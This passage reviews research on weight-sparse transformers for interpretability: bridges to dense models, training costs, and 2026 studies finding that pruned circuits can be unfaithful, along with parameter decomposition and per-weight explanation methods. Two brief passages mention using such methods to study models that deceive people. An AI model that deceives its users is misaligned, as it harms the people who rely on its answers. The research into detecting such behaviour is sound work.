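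Even a small translation error may change the result if it affects information that later layers use. Two more loss terms therefore penalise any difference from the dense model's own predictions when the two models are joined by a bridge. In one, the dense model runs up to some point, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the computation. In the other, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. The sparse model also continues to learn from ordinary code.

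Ideally, training would cover every possible mixture of sparse and dense layers. A model with four blocks has eight layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, so there are $2^8=256$ mixtures. To keep the number manageable, the researchers used only mixtures that switch once between the sparse and dense models.

They tried the bridges on a dense model with four blocks. First they found a circuit in the sparse model and picked a channel that seemed to represent one concept. They then calculated how that channel would change if the prompt were different, and translated the change into the dense model:

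$$
\Delta_t=s\,\big(a'_t-a_t\big)\,r .
$$

Here $a_t$ is the channel's activation at token $t$, $a'_t$ is its activation on the other prompt, $r$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel in the dense model, and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. The researchers added $\Delta_t$ to the dense model's activations.

In the first experiment, the channel represented the type of quote. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the change moved the channel towards its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model then became much more likely to predict a closing single quote. In the second, the channel was strongly negative on lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. The prompt ended in `return True`, which needs a new line, and the change moved the channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to predict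 a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment.

These experiments show that a channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that affects the dense model in the expected way, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit to compute or read that direction. The evidence is also limited because it comes from two tasks in one small model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

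### Why the models are small

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because processors handle scattered zeros inefficiently. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the other units together perform about 60 trillion. A program that skips zeros has to use the slower units, so it must avoid about fifteen sixteenths of the multiplications to match the speed of a dense program. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

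Training also wastes computation in ways that sparsity doesn't prevent. The method computes a change for every weight to decide which to keep, even if it then discards 999 out of 1,000. It also starts from a dense model, and many neurons become inactive during training but still use computation. Better programs could reduce some of this waste. But Gao and colleagues don't expect networks with scattered zeros to ever approach the efficiency of dense ones, even on special hardware, because that hardware would need extra space for wires between arbitrary positions. They therefore consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way.

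The researchers have also not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The tasks they studied are simple, and a complex behaviour in a more capable model could have a circuit too large for a person to read, even with sparse weights. They add that such a model might do some things in ways that have no simple description.

The circuits also fall short of a strict test of fidelity called causal scrubbing. The test requires that two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, and that an irrelevant node be replaceable by its value on any other text. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to meet than a test that replaces each irrelevant node with its average value.

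### Plans for larger models and work since 2025

Gao and colleagues hope eventually to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They propose a series of sparse models up to that level. If sparse and dense models share circuit patterns, researchers could learn from the series what to look for in leading models. At the present overhead, the last model in the series would need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense model.

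They also suggest an option that takes less compute: connecting a sparse model to a leading dense model only for a narrow and important kind of text, such as cases where the model deceives someone or refuses a request. These behaviours are much harder to define than the type of a quotation mark. On the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to things such as a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

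As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger transformer of this kind or further experiments with bridges. The abstract for Gao and colleagues' presentation at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gave tens of millions of nonzero weights as the limit.

Researchers have pretrained sparse models with billions of weights for efficiency, but those models aren't nearly sparse enough for people to read. At 90% sparsity, a neuron in a model with 4,096 channels still takes input from about 410 of them. Readability depends on how many connections each neuron has, so a wider model must be sparser to be equally readable.

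Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a sparse model with 26.8 million nonzero weights to compare with another method. On two of four tasks, ablating the model's circuits did almost no harm or improved performance, so those circuits were not necessary. This is a weak test of the original approach, because the model had no activation sparsity and about 32% of its weights were nonzero, so each neuron reads from around 240 channels on average rather than a few dozen.

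Yan and colleagues instead start from a trained dense model and replace a weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse matrices, $W\approx AB$. This creates a layer of intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs, and researchers can search for circuits among these units. Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small.

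Replacing every matrix in GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90, because the small errors in each layer added up. Further training of the nonzero values reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of the sparse model trained from scratch. The whole process used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch. However, the researchers did the further training to improve text prediction rather than to copy GPT-2's computation, so the final model may have moved away from the one they wanted to explain.

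Another approach makes attention sparse and leaves the weights dense. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added an on/off gate to each link between two tokens in existing models, then trained the models to use as few links as possible without exceeding a set loss. OLMo-7B kept only 0.44% of its links, or one or two per token in each head at the text length they used, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits in the sparse versions of their models had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The method works in a much larger model (7 billion parameters) than weight-sparse training has reached, but it mainly clarifies how information moves between tokens. Each neuron in the MLP layers keeps all its connections.

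## Tests of whether the readable circuits are true to the model, 2026

A readable circuit may still be an inaccurate account of the model it came from. Gao and colleagues showed that their sparse models need the circuits they found, because ablating those circuits made performance collapse. That test doesn't show whether a circuit works the same way once the rest of the model is switched off. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained new sparse models, extracted circuits with almost the same method, and looked for differences between the circuits and the models.

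### Repeating the original experiment

The new models have two layers and learned from a collection of simple English stories. One is dense. In the three sparse ones, between one weight in 64 and one in 500 is nonzero. Drori searched for circuits for three tasks:

- **Pronouns:** continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or a similar sentence about Mia with "she". The prompts use ten names.
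- **Two names:** continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", which matches the first name.
- **Question marks:** end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss, as in the original study. On the question mark task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. In the circuit for two names, for example, an attention head attends mostly to the start of the sentence, where the first name is, and writes a signal that depends on that name's gender.

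Gao and colleagues set removed nodes to their average activations, but Drori set them to zero ("zero ablation") because this usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter on the post was surprised, since their own experiments had generally shown the opposite. In hindsight, Drori thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. The problems described below therefore apply most directly to zero ablation, and nobody seems to have measured how far the original circuits share them.

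### A small circuit for a nonsense task

As a control, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A model would not learn from the stories to write "when rita went to the woods, when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means a probability of about 95% for the correct word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

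The model represents the gender of names, which both tasks require. For the nonsense task, the search only had to connect that information to two arbitrary words. The mask itself may have supplied that connection, much as a supermask makes a random network perform a task.

The smaller circuit for the real task suggests that training prepared the model for pronouns. But a 30-node circuit for another behaviour would be weak evidence that the model has a mechanism for it, unless a comparable nonsense task needed many more nodes.

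### Nodes and attention patterns that change after pruning

In one pronoun circuit, a single attention head carries information from the name to the end of the sentence. In the full model, this head attends strongly to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so in the circuit the head spreads its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still gives the right answer because the head's remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone reading this circuit would miss that the full model locates the name before copying from it.

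Pruning can also change what a node responds to. One node in a circuit for two names is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. This could happen if the node normally receives 1 for any name and −1 for a female name, for a total of 1 on male names and 0 on female ones. If pruning removes the input that responds to any name, the totals become 0 and −1. The gap between male and female names is still 1, so the node still carries the same information.

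In two other, more serious cases, a node has a function in the circuit that it doesn't have in the full model. In a circuit for two names, another node's value at the end of the sentence is positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male, and the node lowers the score of "him". In the full model, its value there doesn't depend on the first name. In a question-mark circuit, a node separates questions from statements, but it doesn't do so in the full model. Drori presents these as examples and doesn't say how common such cases are.

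### Circuits that follow a different rule

The two-name prompts used in the search always paired a male name with a female one. Two rules therefore give the right answer:

- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

The rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. For "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", matching the first name's gender gives "him", while choosing the opposite of the second name's gender gives "her".

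Drori tested a model with 3,072 channels, counting only the probabilities of "him" and "her". The model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts. It must therefore rely mainly on the first name, because the other rule would almost always fail on same-gender prompts.

Drori then ran the search 100 times, with different random starting masks and different orders of examples. In 77 runs, the circuit met the target loss of 0.15 that Gao and colleagues used. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they implemented the rule based on the second name. These circuits fail the fidelity check. The search also fails the stability check, because changing only the random seed can produce a circuit with the opposite behaviour.

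The full model may also use this rule to a small extent. It does slightly worse on same-gender prompts, which would make sense if the second name had a small influence on its answers. If so, some circuits may isolate a minor part of the mechanism and leave out the main part. Adding same-gender prompts to the search would probably prevent this error, but a researcher would first have to think of the alternative rule. In the original study, the bracket-counting circuit did better on this kind of test because it predicted mistakes that the full model also made.

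### How layer normalisation can amplify a small signal

Before each layer and before the final prediction, a transformer applies layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size by dividing it by its length, up to a constant factor. This can make a tiny circuit look more capable than it is.

Suppose that 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction that favours "she", and that everything else in the stream has a length of 30 at right angles to that direction. After rescaling, the signal for "she" is

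$$
\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+30^2}}\approx0.32 .
$$

Now suppose that a circuit keeps only one of the 20 nodes, and that the rest of its stream has a length of 0.5. Its signal is

$$
\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}}\approx0.71 .
$$

The circuit keeps a twentieth of the original signal but favours "she" more than twice as strongly, because pruning also removed nearly everything that competed with the signal.

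Drori found that the final activations were smaller in pruned models, then repeated the searches with the scaling factors fixed at their full-model values. In the example, this would reduce the circuit's signal to about 0.016. With the factors fixed, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so ordinary pruning had benefited considerably from the rescaling.

But fixing the scale did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the model with 3,072 channels, it improved performance on same-gender prompts, but in a model with 1,024 channels, it made performance worse. Drori chose the search settings once for each model and reused them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice might explain the difference.

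Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising. The next step would be to find a good measure of fidelity, change the pruning method to satisfy it, and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

Such a measure is hard to find. Drori tried counting how many of a model's 20 most important nodes, judged by ablation, were in its circuit. Every circuit examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes had no clear meaning and were active on many kinds of text. They might only keep the activations within their normal range, in which case a circuit could leave them out and still describe the mechanism correctly.

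### Switching off random or adversarial subsets

One reply to the post came from a researcher whose team develops parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into new parts. The researcher blamed the usual practice of switching off everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose one unit adds 3 to the score of the right word and another subtracts 3. Switching off both leaves the score unchanged because their effects cancel, so a search can discard both as irrelevant. Switching off only one changes the score by 3, which shows that each matters. In a large model, a search through thousands of nodes may find a set whose removal happens to produce the desired answer.

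The proposed remedy is to switch off only a random subset of the units outside the circuit. A faithful circuit should give nearly the same answer whichever subset is off. If each of the two units in the example has a 50% chance of being switched off, half of the draws will remove exactly one and reveal the problem.

Random draws can still miss harmful combinations of many units. For example, a particular on/off pattern across 20 units comes up about once in a million draws. The stricter version therefore uses an optimisation, called an adversary, to search for the subset whose removal raises the loss most.

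An adversary can also be so powerful that even a correct circuit fails. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant units each raise or lower the score by 0.01 at random. Their combined effect is usually only about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only the units that raise the score can lower it by about 5. The reply therefore recommends that the adversary use one choice of units for a whole batch of examples, so that it cannot exploit the noise in each example separately.

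### Splitting dense weights into better units

Training with sparse weights changes the model to make its units readable, whereas parameter decomposition looks for better units in the weights of a dense model without changing it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. This method looks for parts that are as simple as possible and add up to the original weights, with only a few parts needed for any one input.

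*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reported that that method took too much computation to be practical and was sensitive to its settings. The paper proposed a more scalable method that tests the parts with random ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then added an adversary.

The latest method splits each weight matrix into parts that read one direction and write one direction. If part $c$ reads direction $V_c$ and writes direction $U_c$, it turns an input $x$ into $U_c(V_c^{\top}x)$, and the matrix is approximately $\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}$. For example:

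$$
\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

On the input (1, 1), the full matrix gives (4, 4). The right-hand part of the sum gives (0, 0), so removing it changes nothing, whereas removing any single weight from the original matrix would change the output. On the input (1, −1), only the right-hand part is needed. A mask over the parts can therefore separate these two functions, which a mask over individual weights can't do. The matrix can also be split into more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate features in superposition.

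For each token, a second network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every part. Training multiplies each part by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, so a part with an importance of 0 can be fully or partly removed, while a part with an importance of 1 is left unchanged. The loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones under both random and adversarial choices of $m_c$. It also keeps the importances low, discourages parts that matter on many tokens, and keeps the sum of the parts close to the original weights.

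#### The largest model so far

The largest whole model anyone appears to have decomposed this way has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 28 million parameters outside its embeddings into almost 39,000 parts, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. An average token needed 205 of the parts in use, or about 2%.

The selected parts reproduce most of the model's ability. The original model's loss of 2.71 rises to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.99 when the importances are used as the masks. These gaps are significant because the original model reached those losses after about 27% and 9% of its training computation, respectively.

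Bushnaq and colleagues also used the parts to study single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a circuit that could predict "her" with every other part switched off, and found that six parts were enough. Some carry information about gender from "princess" to the next word, while the others respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. When the circuit also had to withstand random and adversarial ablations, the search kept 150 parts. The table gives the probability of "her" when the parts outside the circuit are ablated in different ways.

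| What happens to the parts outside the circuit | Circuit with 6 parts | Circuit with 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off according to their importance | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Reduced at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Reduced by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The adversarial test shows that the six-part circuit is less faithful to the model than it seems. The circuit predicts "her" after "The lady lost", but gives it a much higher probability than the full model does, which is also a sign of poor fidelity. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts are enough to promote "her", but not to suppress other parts of the model that would predict something else. Random ablation did not expose this problem, so it may be too weak a test.

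The larger circuit is still incomplete, since the adversary can lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. It is also much harder to understand, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 parts. For "The prince lost", the same procedure kept 160 parts, 95 of which were also in the "princess" circuit at the same positions. The parts that carry femaleness were missing from the "prince" circuit, as one would hope.

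Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the published work on finding circuits by masking probably has the same problem. That is plausible for any search that only switches off everything outside the circuit, but they tested only one small model. Nobody appears to have used an adversary to test the circuits that Gao and colleagues described by hand, or the much larger CodeLlama circuits.

#### How much robustness is enough

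The decomposition as a whole is only moderately robust. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far an adversary could move the model's predictions by changing only the supposedly unimportant parts, on a scale where 0 means no change. The predictions moved by 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The researchers don't consider complete robustness necessary, because a strong adversary can exploit noise, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough.

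They also tested their understanding by editing the model. They found a part that is active on emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would continue an emoticon with "o". The edit worked, but a small set of added weights trained on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. They say they chose this example because the model had a few parts used only for emoticons.

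The Alignment Forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which has the same title, describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models. One commenter doubted that it would capture the most important mechanisms, because the method favours parts that matter on few tokens, and a mechanism for something like deception might be active much of the time in a model that deceives people.

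Researchers have found fidelity problems in other methods too. Drori suggested checking attribution graphs, which trace how strongly each component of a model influences later ones on a given prompt, and expected them to be more faithful than pruned circuits. Some of these graphs use cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's layers with a few active features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests them on a small network that computes logical functions by a known mechanism. The transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers.

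### Whether two models share a circuit

How two models are compared can also determine whether they seem to work the same way. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained eight-layer transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Some were dense, and others had 25% to 90% of their weights at zero, so they were far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' models.

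Sheng and Fu compared the circuits of a dense model and a 75% sparse one. The circuits' overlap in groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance, but the overlap between each model's ten highest-scoring attention heads was high. Many heads had tied scores, however, and the program always broke the ties in the same way. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random, the overlap in top heads fell sharply.

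This effect could be large. If 128 heads all had the same score and the program always took the first ten, any two models would share all ten. If it chose ten at random for each model, two models would share fewer than one on average.

Some of Sheng and Fu's tasks need one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, while others combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". In a sparse model, they ablated the components in the circuit for a combined task that were not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy fell on the combined task but was mostly preserved on the single-rule tasks. This is good evidence that the extra components help to combine the rules, even though the exact list of components depends on the method.

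### Explaining one weight at a time

These tests all begin with a chosen behaviour, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim begin with a single nonzero weight and ask on which tokens it matters. They set the weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and show those tokens to a language model, which writes up to 100 short rules that might describe them, each as a small program.

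To score a rule $f$, they keep the weight at zero except where the rule applies, and measure the loss $L_f$. They then do the opposite, restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply, which gives the loss $L_{\neg f}$. If $L_0$ is the normal loss and $\Delta L$ is the change in loss from removing the weight everywhere, the two scores are

$$
\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{\Delta L},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{\Delta L}.
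$$

A good rule has a recovery near 100% and an inverse near 0%. For one weight in the model that Gao and colleagues released, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". Removing the weight everywhere changed the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at those two words undid 100% of the change (the recovery), and restoring it everywhere else undid 0% (the inverse).

A weight counts as explained if its best rule has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, since a rule that applied to every token would always have perfect recovery. As a control, a rule that picks a random 40% of tokens should have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, so it would fail both tests.

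Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the rules on text the language model had not seen. The table gives the percentage of sampled weights that passed. To pass in the last column, a weight's average score over ten new samples had to reach the threshold and be reliably better than that of an uninformative rule.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
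| Sparse code model (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model (Drori) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense story model (Drori) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The strictest test gives the most trustworthy figures, 15% and 9.6% in the sparse models compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the dense ones. The workshop abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives higher figures, 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which match the results on one new sample. The full paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the three columns, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

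The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. At the same threshold, they differed by up to about 30 percentage points across four rule-writing models, although the order of the tested models stayed the same. The order also held when only weights with similar effects on the loss were compared. This comparison matters because dense models have very few weights with large effects, and small effects are harder to explain.

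Most weights in the sparse models still have no robust explanation. Some may need a richer kind of rule. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. For this weight, rules based only on the current token failed badly, but a rule that could look back up to eight tokens passed. The programs still can't easily express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person".

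Looking at single weights can also correct a description of a whole neuron. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered", but the rules for its strongest input weights suggest that it does more. Some weights raise its activation on speech verbs, others lower it on verbs of thinking such as "believed", and others respond to punctuation. The neuron's activation sums these effects, so it doesn't show them separately.

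Even a perfect rule explains only when a weight matters, not what it does there. Two weights might both matter only at the word "import", one because it raises the score of a likely module name and the other because it lowers the score of an unlikely one. Removing weights one at a time can also miss those that can substitute for each other, since the loss may barely change until both are gone. Of the speech-verb neuron's 86 nonzero input weights, 66 had effects too small to measure individually, and their combined effect is unknown.
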